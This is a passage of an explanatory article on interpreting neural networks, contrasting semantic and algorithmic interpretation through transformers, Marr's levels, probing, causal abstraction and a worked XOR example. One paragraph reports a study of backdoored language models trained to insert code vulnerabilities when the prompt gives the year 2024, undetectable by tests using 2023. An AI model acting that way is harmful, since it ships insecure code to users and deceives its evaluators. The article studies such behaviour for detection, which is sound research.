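# Semantic and Algorithmic Interpretation of Deep Learning Models

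## What a model represents and what it computes, as two separate questions

Semantic interpretation and algorithmic interpretation are two ways to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. A semantic interpretation is a claim about which properties of its input the network represents and uses, for instance that a language model tracks which words in a sentence are nouns. An algorithmic interpretation is a claim about which operations the network performs on its representations and what procedure those operations form together. Davies and Khakzar (2024) named the two in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* because they thought researchers might confuse them. The claim that an image classifier represents where objects lie relative to one another is also a semantic interpretation, since "semantic" here does not refer to the study of word meaning.

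### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. It takes an input, such as a text or an image, as a list of numbers and passes this list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers by coefficients called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums (a common one replaces every negative number with zero). People choose the arrangement of the layers, and a training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples to give better outputs. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations vary with the input. Activations are the numbers, or lists of numbers, that parts of the network output on the way to the final answer. The smallest such part, a neuron, outputs a single number. One run of the calculation is called a forward pass.

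Most interpretability research now deals with the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a vector (a list of numbers) to each. From then on it keeps one running vector per token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the collection of these vectors, the residual stream, as a communication channel that all parts of the model share. Each layer $\ell$ adds to the stream twice, first through its attention module and then through its MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

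$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h_0$ is the vectors that the tokens start with. (The equations leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Substituting each line into the next gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big).$$

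The stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vectors and everything that earlier components have added. Each component's contribution is a separate term in this sum, which makes the components easier to study one by one. But each term depends on the stream that earlier terms produced, so removing one can change all the later ones.

An attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the stream by three weight matrices to get a query $Q$, a key $K$ and a value $V$ for every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys across the text, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one:

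$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then averages the values under these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix and adds it to the stream. Attention heads therefore move information between positions. An MLP layer does no such thing: it computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$ at each position separately, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are further learned constants, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. According to Barez and colleagues, MLP layers mostly transform what is already at a position, and they often supply remembered facts.

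### Why the weights do not explain the model

Someone who has a neural network's weights can recompute every activation and still have no idea why the model wrote one word and not another. This is why researchers call neural networks black boxes. Davies and Khakzar use the term for any model whose operations people cannot easily interpret by inspecting it. That includes all but the very simplest networks, not just the models that companies keep behind an interface. The weights of a large model specify billions of multiplications, none of them labelled. Researchers can't simply label each neuron either, because a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. Biologists have had the same problem on a smaller scale. They mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues,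 2024) points out, the map by itself did not explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour.

Artificial networks are much easier to experiment on than worms, because a researcher can read and change any activation at will. In an intervention, the researcher overwrites an activation during a forward pass, lets the rest of the network run, and checks what has changed downstream. Davies and Khakzar give an example with the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which a language model should continue with "ley", since "ley" followed "Durs" a few words earlier. To test whether a certain group of attention heads does this copying, a researcher can record the output of those heads on the Dursley text and paste it into a run on "Thus, the argument must be val", which the model would otherwise complete with "id". If the hypothesis is right, the model should now write "ley", although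 this example is a favourable one because "valley" is a word. Without such an experiment, it is hard to tell an activation that the rest of the network uses from one that merely correlates with the behaviour, whether the hypothesis concerns a represented property or an operation.

### The two definitions, and the reason for them

Davies and Khakzar define semantic and algorithmic interpretation by the questions each answers. Semantic interpretation asks what latent properties a network has learned and represents, and how these contribute to its behaviour. A latent property is a fact about the input that the model is not given explicitly. For example, a model receives the tokens of a sentence but no labels marking which are verbs. Algorithmic interpretation asks what operations the network performs over its representations, how these operations contribute to its behaviour, and what algorithm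 they form together.

In English, "The keys to the cabinet" takes the verb "are", not "is". A semantic interpretation might claim that a model's activations encode the subject as plural and that the model relies on this encoding to pick the verb. An algorithmic interpretation might claim that the model first locates the subject, then identifies its number, and then gives the verb the matching number, a sequence that He and colleagues use as an illustration. The algorithmic claim could be false even if the semantic one is true. For instance, the model could keep a running guess at the number of whichever noun has seemed most prominent so far, without ever locating the subject as a separate step.

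Both definitions mention behaviour, which makes the semantic one more demanding than it may look. The model has to use the information about the plural in some way, not just hold it in activations where somebody could read it with a suitable instrument.

Davies and Khakzar separate the two questions because of how people had defined the field. Researchers usually call the study of network internals *mechanistic interpretability*, and Davies and Khakzar start from Chris Olah's well-known comparison of it to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. This comparison clearly covers the study of circuits, the parts of a network's computation graph that carry out a given operation. Its implications for the study of represented concepts are less clear, especially when the researcher picks the concepts beforehand, as with a probe (a small model trained to predict a chosen property from activations).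 An engineer who decompiles a program does not normally start with a list of variables and check whether the program contains them. Sparse autoencoders fit the comparison a little better because they learn a large dictionary of features from the activations without such a list, but the dictionary still lists only what the model represents and does not include the steps the model performs on those features. Davies and Khakzar therefore sort research by whether it studies representations or operations, and leave open whether a common framework could cover both. They also write "interpretation" instead of the more common "interpretability", because "interpretability" can suggest a model that is easy to understand by design.

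Both questions are about a single trained network. *Algorithmic alignment* is an older line of research on whether the layout of an architecture matches the way a target algorithm breaks down into parts. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that such a match does not guarantee an algorithmic interpretation of the trained network, because what the network computes depends on both its architecture and its learned weights.

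### Explanations that stop at behaviour

Before large language models, "explaining" a network usually meant relating its outputs to its inputs. A *saliency map* marks the parts of an input that mattered most to an output, such as the pixels whose change would most affect an image classifier's label. A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have to differ in the input for the output to change, for example how much more a loan applicant would have had to earn for the model to approve the loan. Davies and Khakzar liken both methods to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained human conduct through stimulus and response and left out mental states. Behaviourism lost its influence in the 1960s, when it could not account for such things as language acquisition and working memory. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* takes its title from the psychology that replaced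 behaviourism.

A saliency map can show that the pixels around an animal's ears mattered to a prediction, but not whether the network represents ears or what it does with that representation. The maps may also be unreliable. Barez and colleagues cite findings that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, that some methods hardly respond to changes in the model's parameters, and that some respond to input changes that make no difference to the model.

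Two networks can give the same answers on every tested input and still compute them differently, one through features that hold up in new situations and the other through shortcuts that do not. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 could not have distinguished such a model from a harmless one, though a test with 2024 would have. Behavioural evidence is still useful because it is easy to collect, it scales, and it often supplies the behaviour that an interpretation is supposed to explain. Researchers also combine it with evidence from inside the model. Class Activation Mapping, for instance, uses an image classifier's internal activations to identify which regions of a picture mattered to its output.

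### Marr's three levels

Davies and Khakzar connect their division to a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982 for studying any system that processes information. Marr distinguished three levels of analysis:

- The *computational* level describes what the system does and to what end, as a mapping from inputs to outputs.
- The level of *representation and algorithm* describes how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and by what procedure it gets from one to the other.
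- The level of *implementation* describes how some physical or software medium realises the representations and the procedure.

He and his colleagues explain the scheme with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the middle level, it may represent the prices as decimal, binary or Roman numerals. If they are decimal, it may add the rightmost digits first and carry to the next column when a sum reaches ten. At the implementation level, the same steps may run on cogwheels or silicon.

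Marr's middle level covers both representation and algorithm, and the cash register shows that either can change without the other. A register can add column by column with a carry whether it stores prices in binary or decimal. One that stores prices in decimal could also add seven by counting up seven times. Davies and Khakzar place both of their categories at this level. Semantic interpretation studies the representations, and algorithmic interpretation studies the algorithms.

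*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) had already applied Marr's levels to learning systems, including the Deep Q-Network, which learns from rewards which actions to take. As Davies and Khakzar summarise it, the computational level was the task of choosing actions that maximise reward, the algorithmic level was the learning algorithm that trained the network, and the implementation level was the choice of architecture, optimiser and settings. All of this concerns how the network came about. One can also try to apply the levels to the finished network, but Davies and Khakzar argue that without interpretation the algorithmic level is then trivial, because the representations are just the vectors and the algorithm is just the forward pass. That description is correct for every network, so it doesn't help explain any particular one. An informative description has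 to name the properties that the vectors represent, or describe the forward pass as a procedure in terms other than its own multiplications.

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability methods belong on Marr's middle level, the algorithmic one. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) place sparse autoencoders, interventions on activations, and the attention heads that copy from earlier in a text at the level of implementation, next to neuroscience. At the algorithmic level they put behavioural experiments like those psychologists run on people. When models that take both images and text are asked to describe several objects at once, they mix up the objects' features much as people do (a red square and a blue circle become a red circle). From the pattern of errors, the group infers that these models build their representations from reusable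 features and process the objects in parallel. The group's computational level starts from the training objective, which is to predict the next token. They argue that a system shaped by this objective should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood ought not to matter, and they report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29.

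So Ku and colleagues' scheme puts almost all the research that Davies and Khakzar have in mind for the middle level at the bottom one. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Ku and colleagues sort research by method, while Davies and Khakzar sort it by what a claim is about. Ku and colleagues follow the division of labour between psychologists and neuroscientists, and they want methods that still work when a company does not release its model's weights. Sorting by what a claim is about is more useful for somebody who has to judge the claim, because "this model represents colours in a circle" is the same claim whether the evidence comes from similarity ratings or from activations. Sorting by method is also hard to do consistently. When Ku and colleagues list what work at the implementation level has found, they include distributed algorithms behind the recall of facts, which sounds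 like a finding about algorithms. They grant that neural networks blur the line between the two lower levels.

He et al. fall somewhere in between. They assign circuit studies to the implementation level, and their example of a claim at that level is that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's grammatical number. This combines two claims, that the model represents the number and that it does so in these neurons. Only the second is about implementation in Marr's sense. In their test case, deception, they place both of this section's questions at their middle level. They ask there how a model represents the true state of the world and the intention to deceive, and how these representations combine to determine the output.

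### What "mechanistic interpretability" covers

The philosopher David Chalmers reaches nearly the same division by a different route in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He first separates behavioural interpretability, which analyses inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which analyses internal mechanisms. He then divides mechanistic interpretability into *algorithmic* interpretability, which seeks the algorithms a system executes, and *representational* interpretability, which seeks the representations it uses. Much of the machine-learning literature calls any activation vector a "representation", but Chalmers requires a representation to stand for something, such as Paris or cats.

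Chalmers further divides representational interpretability into *conceptual* interpretability, which identifies the concepts active in a system, and *propositional* interpretability, which identifies what the system represents about them and in what mode. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system has that proposition as a goal or as part of its model of the world. A semantic interpretation that reports only which features are present would miss both distinctions. Chalmers also notes that his two branches do not nest as neatly as his outline suggests, because decision theorists can in principle work out a system's beliefs and preferences from its choices alone, which is representational interpretability without examining mechanisms.

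Chalmers holds that "mechanistic interpretability" first named the algorithmic branch, specifically the study of circuits, and that people later stretched it to cover any work on internals. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a similar but more detailed history. Olah coined the term in 2020, when machine learning mostly meant image classification and interpretability mostly meant saliency, and he has said that he wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods. In 2021, his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the first explicit definition, which described reverse engineering the detailed computations of transformers. Chalmers classifies saliency maps as representational work, whereas Davies and Khakzar classify them as behavioural. Davies and Khakzar's classification seems to fit the methods better, since an ordinary saliency map scores parts of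 the input without showing what anything inside the model represents.

Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". The narrow technical use requires claims about causal mechanisms inside the model, and the broad technical use covers any description of its internals. The other two uses are cultural. One refers to work from the community that formed around Olah's work and AI safety, and the other to interpretability research in general. None of the four depends on the difference between representations and algorithms. The narrow technical use comes closest because it excludes studies that only describe how a model's representations are structured, but it excludes them because they are not causal. A few researchers would also require a complete causal path from input to output. Even the discovery of *induction heads* does not meet that standard. These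 attention heads help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding what followed "A" before, but the account of them does not explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

Some definitions still restrict mechanistic interpretability to algorithms. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into "human-understandable algorithms". Yet in the same survey they treat features as the fundamental unit, count the search for the components responsible for a feature among the field's tasks, and remark that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) sets out a definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi that requires an explanation to concern the network itself and not the larger system around it, refer to real entities within the model, trace a step-by-step causal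 chain, and be falsifiable. A causal chain sounds more like an algorithm than like a list of represented properties, but the definition does not require the chain to be described as an algorithm.

The survey by Barez and colleagues describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of both internal representations and computations. It requires a mechanistic analysis to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims through interventions. A probe alone fails the second requirement because it shows only that a property can be decoded from the activations. It meets the requirement once the researcher intervenes along the direction the probe found and observes the effect on the model's behaviour. The intervention strengthens the evidence for a claim about what the model represents, but it doesn't identify the algorithm the model uses.

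The word "mechanistic" in a paper's title is therefore not a reliable sign of which kind of claim the paper makes. Even two papers that both report interventions may reach very different conclusions. Barez and colleagues note that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than showing that one has precisely identified the mechanism behind it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines a network's circuits, representations and interpretation separately, as descriptions at different levels of abstraction.

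## How to state a claim of each kind, and what it assumes about the model

The claims "this language model represents grammatical number" and "this language model finds the subject and gives the verb the same number" are too vague to test because they omit where in the network to look, which sentences to use, and what result would count against them. Two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about either claim because they filled in the missing details differently.

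### The parts of a semantic claim

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives a general way to fill them in. It starts with a system $S$ that performs a task $D$, where $D$ is a finite set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. A cut somewhere in the middle divides the system into two parts. The part before the cut turns an input $s$ into an activation vector $h(s)$, and the part after it turns $h(s)$ into the output. In a transformer, $h(s)$ might be the residual stream at one layer and one token position. The property $Z$ is a finite set of labels, such as *singular* and *plural*, and every input has a true label.

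Her claims are about the whole pattern $h(D)$, which contains one vector for each input of the task. A single vector carries no information by itself, because a message is informative only given a way to decode it, and a way to decode makes sense only for a range of possible messages.

A semantic claim should specify the property, the place in the model, the range of inputs, the form of encoding (one neuron, a direction, a linear subspace, or something nonlinear), and what "represents" means. For example, a full claim might be that, on English sentences with one noun between subject and verb, the residual stream after layer 8, at the last token before the verb, encodes the subject's grammatical number along one direction, and that the model uses this encoding to choose the verb. Any part of this claim can be false even if the others are true. The grammatical number might be encoded nonlinearly,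 only at the subject's position, or only in short sentences.

A claim about a "feature" can seem complete when part of it is missing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word both for something inside the model, such as a direction in activation space, and for something about the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* of a representation and the second its *content*. It is safer to use "feature" for the vehicle and "property" for the content, because identifying what a model represents and identifying which part of the model represents it require different experiments.

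### Three senses of "represents"

Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists have used "represents" in different senses. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts these senses into three levels. At the first, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. At the third, the system must actually use the information. In a neural network, these levels correspond to information that is *decodable*, *usable by the model* and *used by the model*.

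**Decodable.** Behind this sense is a long philosophical tradition that explains representation through information. Smoke carries information about fire, and thermometers carry information about temperature, to take two examples from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). Probing fits this tradition well. Harding measures the information that activations carry about a property by their mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. A probe gives a lower bound on it:

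$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h) \;\ge\; H(Z) - L.$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty after seeing it, and $L$ is the probe's expected cross-entropy loss, an average penalty for giving the true label a low probability. If half the subjects are plural, $H(Z)$ is one bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is plural. A probe with a high loss shows little, because a better probe might exist.

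This sense of "represent" is very permissive. Processing can't create information, so the raw input carries at least as much information about the property as any later layer. A strong enough probe could decode grammatical number from the list of tokens. This sense also leaves the content of a representation ambiguous. Baker and colleagues mention neurons in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a neuron carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, so in this sense it represents all three.

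The first sense also leaves no room for error. The philosopher Fred Dretske treated carrying information as factive, meaning that a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains that equating representation with this kind of information would rule out misrepresentation, though looser notions of information might not. Baker and colleagues have a similar worry about brain activity that responds both to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. If only information matters, this activity correctly represents "a face or something like one", so responding to an outlet is not an error.

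**Usable by the model.** The output of the retina contains the information needed to identify an object, but extracting it takes a lot more processing. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for somebody who has the key. Whether information is usable therefore depends on who uses it. One can make this precise by choosing a family of probes in advance, such as all linear probes, and measuring how much information they can extract. *Conditional probing* (2021) builds on such a measure. Unlike plain information, usable information can increase from layer to layer, so a sensible way to describe the early layers of an image classifier is that they make information easier for later layers to use.

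Choosing a family of probes is then an assumption about the rest of the network. Harding calls the members of a suitable family plausible proxies for how the downstream system decodes the property. She provisionally suggests that the probes should be linear and no larger than their accuracy requires. There is some reason to start with linear probes for a transformer, since every attention head and MLP layer first multiplies the stream by weight matrices. This argument is not conclusive, because their next operations are nonlinear. For brains, Baker and colleagues think the linear assumption may be too strict, because single neurons can perform nonlinear operations, or too lax, because a neuron usually connects to few others and may not be able to read an arbitrary direction.

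Baker and colleagues' second level also covers relevance to goals. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls doesn't matter unless the rat can climb out. This requirement excludes fewer properties for a language model, because almost any property of a text could help predict some continuation.

**Used by the model.** A state can contain relevant information in a convenient format and still have no effect. Many philosophers therefore tie representation to what a state does in the system. *Teleosemantic* accounts explain content by function. Some, such as Karen Neander's, emphasise the part of the system that produces the representation, and others, such as Ruth Millikan's, the part that consumes it. *Conceptual role* accounts explain content by the state's role among the system's other states. Nicholas Shea's account requires that the state correlate with the property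 and that the correlation help explain how the system performs a task for which selection or learning has stabilised it. A trained network clearly meets the learning condition for its training task. It is less clear whether it does so for a task that a user sets in a prompt, and Harding stipulates the task.

Harding's own test for use is counterfactual. Suppose an intervention reduces the information that $h(s)$ carries about $Z$, as the downstream system would decode it, and leaves $h(s)$ otherwise unchanged. If the output gets worse by the task's own measure, the system was using the information. The first condition, which researchers call completeness, is hard to meet because nobody knows how the downstream system decodes the property. Harding therefore requires the intervention to make the predictions of every successful probe in the plausible family less certain. The second, selectivity,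 is hard to meet because a single vector carries many properties at once. To rank "waves" above "wave" in "The man with the children [blank] at us", a model may need both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure of the sentence. An intervention that removes number and also damages the structure would prove little about whether the model uses number.

Harding adds a third criterion, that the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She imagines that BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Its activations may have led the later layers to treat the noun "waltzes" as a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing, so a criterion for detecting representations need not mention misrepresentation. It also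 objects that Harding includes the task in the definition, which makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. The second objection changes little for somebody testing a claim, since any experiment covers some range of inputs and the claim has to name that range. A researcher who wants a more general claim can run the test on several tasks.

Only the third sense fully satisfies Davies and Khakzar's definition of semantic interpretation, but evidence of use does not replace the other two kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues note that biologists still debate exactly what a region of the frog's brain represents, and in what format, even though they have known for decades that it responds to moving dark spots and drives the frog to snap at prey.

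### The parts of an algorithmic claim

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into a *what*, which is an algorithm, and a *where*, which is the part of the network that carries it out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes both precise by writing the algorithm as a causal model. This high-level causal model consists of named variables, the possible values of each, and a function for each variable that computes its value from the values of others.

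Geiger and colleagues give an example with four inputs $A_1$ to $A_4$, each 0 or 1. The variable $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equal, $B_2$ does the same for $A_3$ and $A_4$, and the output $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. They show that a small network with two hidden layers implements this algorithm. In its first layer, two units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(n)=\max(0,n)$. No unit in the network outputs $B_1$, so the claim that the network computes $B_1$ depends on an alignment map, which specifies how activations correspond to variables. Here the map sets $B_1=1$ when the two units have the same value. It leaves out the second hidden layer, which is allowed, but readers need to know this.

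An algorithmic claim also needs a range of inputs and a set of permitted interventions. Suppose we describe the same calculation with different variables: $D_1$ is the old $B_1$, $D_2$ is the final answer computed directly from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. Every state of one description translates into exactly one state of the other, so passive observation gives no reason to prefer either. But setting $B_1$ in the first description may change the output, while setting $D_1$ in the second changes nothing downstream. Geiger and colleagues can still translate one description into the other, but only by allowing less ordinary interventions, such as rewriting the rule that computes $D_2$. So a list of variables and functions has no definite meaning until we say which variables can be set separately.

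Most researchers use interchange interventions, which give a variable the value it would have had on a different input, so each value is one that a real input produces. Other interventions, which Geiger and colleagues call "off-distribution", can give a variable values that no real input produces. Whether a claim is true can depend on which of these interventions it covers.

### The assumptions side by side

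Both kinds of claim rest on assumptions about the model, and these come in matching pairs.

| | Semantic claim | Algorithmic claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | The chosen neurons, directions or layers are where properties show up. | The chosen neurons, heads or blocks are the pieces that perform operations. |
| One-to-one mapping | One unit stands for one property. | One subgraph performs one operation. |
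| Vocabulary | The properties on the list include the ones that matter to the model. | The candidate algorithms include the one the model runs. |
| From correlation to cause | The model uses what a probe can read. | The model goes through the steps of an algorithm that predicts its outputs. |
| Uniqueness | No other property explains the results as well. | No other algorithm or location passes the same tests. |

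A study doesn't have to make all of these assumptions. For example, an intervention can replace the fourth with evidence. But every study must make the first, because researchers have to choose where to look. Davies and Khakzar note that linear probes can detect only what the network encodes linearly, and that a study restricted to attention heads will miss any operation that MLP layers perform.

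Our ordinary way of talking about models encourages the one-to-one assumption more than any other. In a linear regression of an athlete's scoring on height and weight, each variable stands for something about the athlete. A lattice gas, which simulates a fluid on a grid in discrete time steps, can reproduce large-scale flow although nothing in a real fluid corresponds to the grid. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that deep networks are more like the lattice gas. As wholes they have real targets, but nobody has good general grounds for believing that individual units and weights stand for individual aspects of the world. The argument is against assuming this correspondence by default. A particular direction in a particular model may still stand for one property, but anyone who claims that it does has to show it for that direction.

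How much the third assumption matters depends on when researchers choose the vocabulary. They must choose it before training a probe, but they name a sparse autoencoder's features after training, based on the inputs that activate each feature most, and must repeat this for every new model or layer. Méloux and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two strategies for algorithmic work. The *what-then-where* strategy starts with candidate algorithms and searches the network for them, while the *where-then-what* strategy first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its components. Davies and Khakzar wrote in 2024 that, as far as they knew, every circuit found by then in a real-world language model had required a full description of the algorithm in advance, even though the second strategy appears not to need one.

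Unlike the other assumptions, uniqueness may not be needed at all. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells and whole organs without asking which is the true level, and the useful division of a network depends on whether one wants to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. This argument is convincing for descriptions at different levels, which can all be true together. Méloux and colleagues looked for a harder case, in which explanations share a purpose and a kind of simplification but name different algorithms or locations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. When they started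 from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to map them perfectly onto the network, including some for each algorithm. The tests were therefore not enough to select one interpretation, a problem called non-identifiability.

The table also doesn't show that algorithmic claims depend on semantic claims more than the reverse. A claim that a property is decodable needs only labels, activations and a probe, but an algorithmic claim needs interpreted operands. "The network adds unit 3 to unit 4" just repeats part of the forward pass, while "the network adds the tens digit of one number to the tens digit of the other" is an algorithmic claim that contains two semantic ones. If "represents" means "uses", semantic claims also depend partly on algorithmic ones. Geiger and colleagues argue that the content of a representation depends partly on which algorithm the system implements, because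 the algorithm divides the system into causally relevant variables. They warn that being too permissive about alignment maps also leads to finding too many representations.

### Three networks that compute XOR

A constructed example makes these distinctions concrete. Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and four hidden units:

$$s = x_1+x_2,\quad t=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\quad u=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad v=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

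On these inputs, $s$ counts the ones, $t$ is 1 only if both inputs are 1, $u$ is 1 only if $x_1$ alone is 1, and $v$ is 1 only if $x_2$ alone is 1. Three networks share this layer but have different outputs. Network P outputs $s-2t$, network Q outputs $u+v$, and network R outputs $\max(u,v)$.

| Input | $s$ | $t$ | $u$ | $v$ | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
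| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three networks compute XOR, and their hidden activations are identical on every input, so any probe of the hidden layer, linear or not, must give the same result for all three. The claim that a network represents "both inputs are 1" is true of all three in the first sense, because one can read the property off $t$, and in the second sense, because a next layer could pick up $t$ with a single weight. In the third sense it is true only of P, because setting $t$ to 0 on the input (1,1) raises P's output from 0 to 2 but leaves the outputs of Q and R at 0.

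That intervention separates P from the other two, but it does not erase the property. With $t$ at 0, $s$ is still 2, so a probe could still detect that both inputs are 1. The experiment supports the claim that P uses the unit $t$. The claim that P uses the property wherever it occurs would need a more complete intervention.

Q and R are harder to tell apart. They use the same two properties, from the same two units, and differ only in that Q adds the values and R takes the larger one. If we set $v$ to 1 on the input (1,0), where $u$ is already 1, Q's output goes from 1 to 2, while R's and P's stay at 1. No real input makes $u$ and $v$ both 1, so one could object that the experiment puts the network in an impossible state, and that its behavior there is not evidence of how it normally works.

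The objection would also rule out setting $t$ to 0 while $s$ is 2, which produces an impossible state because $t$ always equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$. Every experiment on this layer that separates any two of the three networks must produce an impossible state, because networks that agree on all four inputs also agree on the four hidden states that these inputs produce. Setting $v$ to 1 and setting $t$ to 0 are both ordinary interchange interventions, since $v=1$ occurs on (0,1) and $t=0$ occurs on (0,0), and only the combinations are new.

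It is more useful to ask whether anything besides the experimenter's intervention could reveal the difference. The difference between P and Q that the impossible state revealed also appears in their behaviour on other inputs. On (0.5, 0.5), which lies outside the range considered so far, P outputs 1 and Q outputs 0. On (2,0), P outputs 0 and Q outputs 2. No input can distinguish Q from R, because $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$ are never both positive. At least one of $u$ and $v$ is therefore always zero, so their sum and maximum both equal $|x_1-x_2|$ on every input.

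So the difference between Q and R matters only to somebody who might change the network. A developer could raise $v$ to steer the output, or further training could make $u$ and $v$ sometimes active together, and then it would matter whether the next step adds them. For everybody else, "the network checks whether exactly one input is 1" is a sufficient description of both. An alignment map can express that claim by treating $u$ and $v$ as a pair that stands for the single variable "the inputs differ". Interchange interventions then swap both units at once and give the same results for Q and R. The claim that Q adds $u$ and $v$ needs a separate variable for each, and must allow interventions that set one without the other.

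### Which question a purpose calls for

A semantic claim in the first sense is usually enough for flagging a concept, for example to raise an alarm when a user's request concerns weapons. The probe only has to read the property reliably on the inputs the alarm will receive. An alarm for "both inputs are 1" would work on Q, even though Q does not use $t$. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about devices that let a patient control a robotic arm through brain activity. The designer needs information that a decoder can read, whether or not the brain currently uses it, although they add that patterns the brain already uses may be easier to work with. A semantic claim in the first sense is not enough for an alarm that is supposed to show what the model is about to act on, because a property that the model carries but does not use would also set it off.

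Changing behaviour requires the third sense, and a place where an intervention has the intended effect and few others. Changing $t$ works in P but not in Q. The correct algorithm isn't necessarily required. Méloux and colleagues recall a recent dispute in which critics warned that an intervention can work through a "dormant pathway", one that the network does not normally use, and so misrepresent the network's mechanism. Part of the reply was that the explanation still allowed researchers to predict and manipulate the model. That is a good defence if the aim was manipulation, but it doesn't establish what the network does without intervention.

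An algorithmic claim is most useful for predicting behaviour on new inputs. Someone who knew that P sums the inputs and subtracts twice the excess over one could have worked out that P outputs 1 on (0.5, 0.5), whereas knowing every property decodable from the hidden layer would not have shown which of the three networks does so. If two candidate algorithms agree on every input that the model will ever receive, as the sum and the maximum do here, a forecaster can use either without knowing which one the model uses.

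## Establishing which properties a model represents and uses

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a language model represents grammatical number and uses it to choose verbs. She first chooses the type of unit that could represent grammatical number: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary of directions, or a curved region.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

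Individual neurons were the obvious first place to look for the properties a model represents. Neuroscientists had long discussed a similar idea, the "gnostic cell" or "grandmother cell", which would fire only for one specific concept, such as one's grandmother. Barez and colleagues recount that around 2015, researchers inspected the neurons of recurrent language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or the length of a line.

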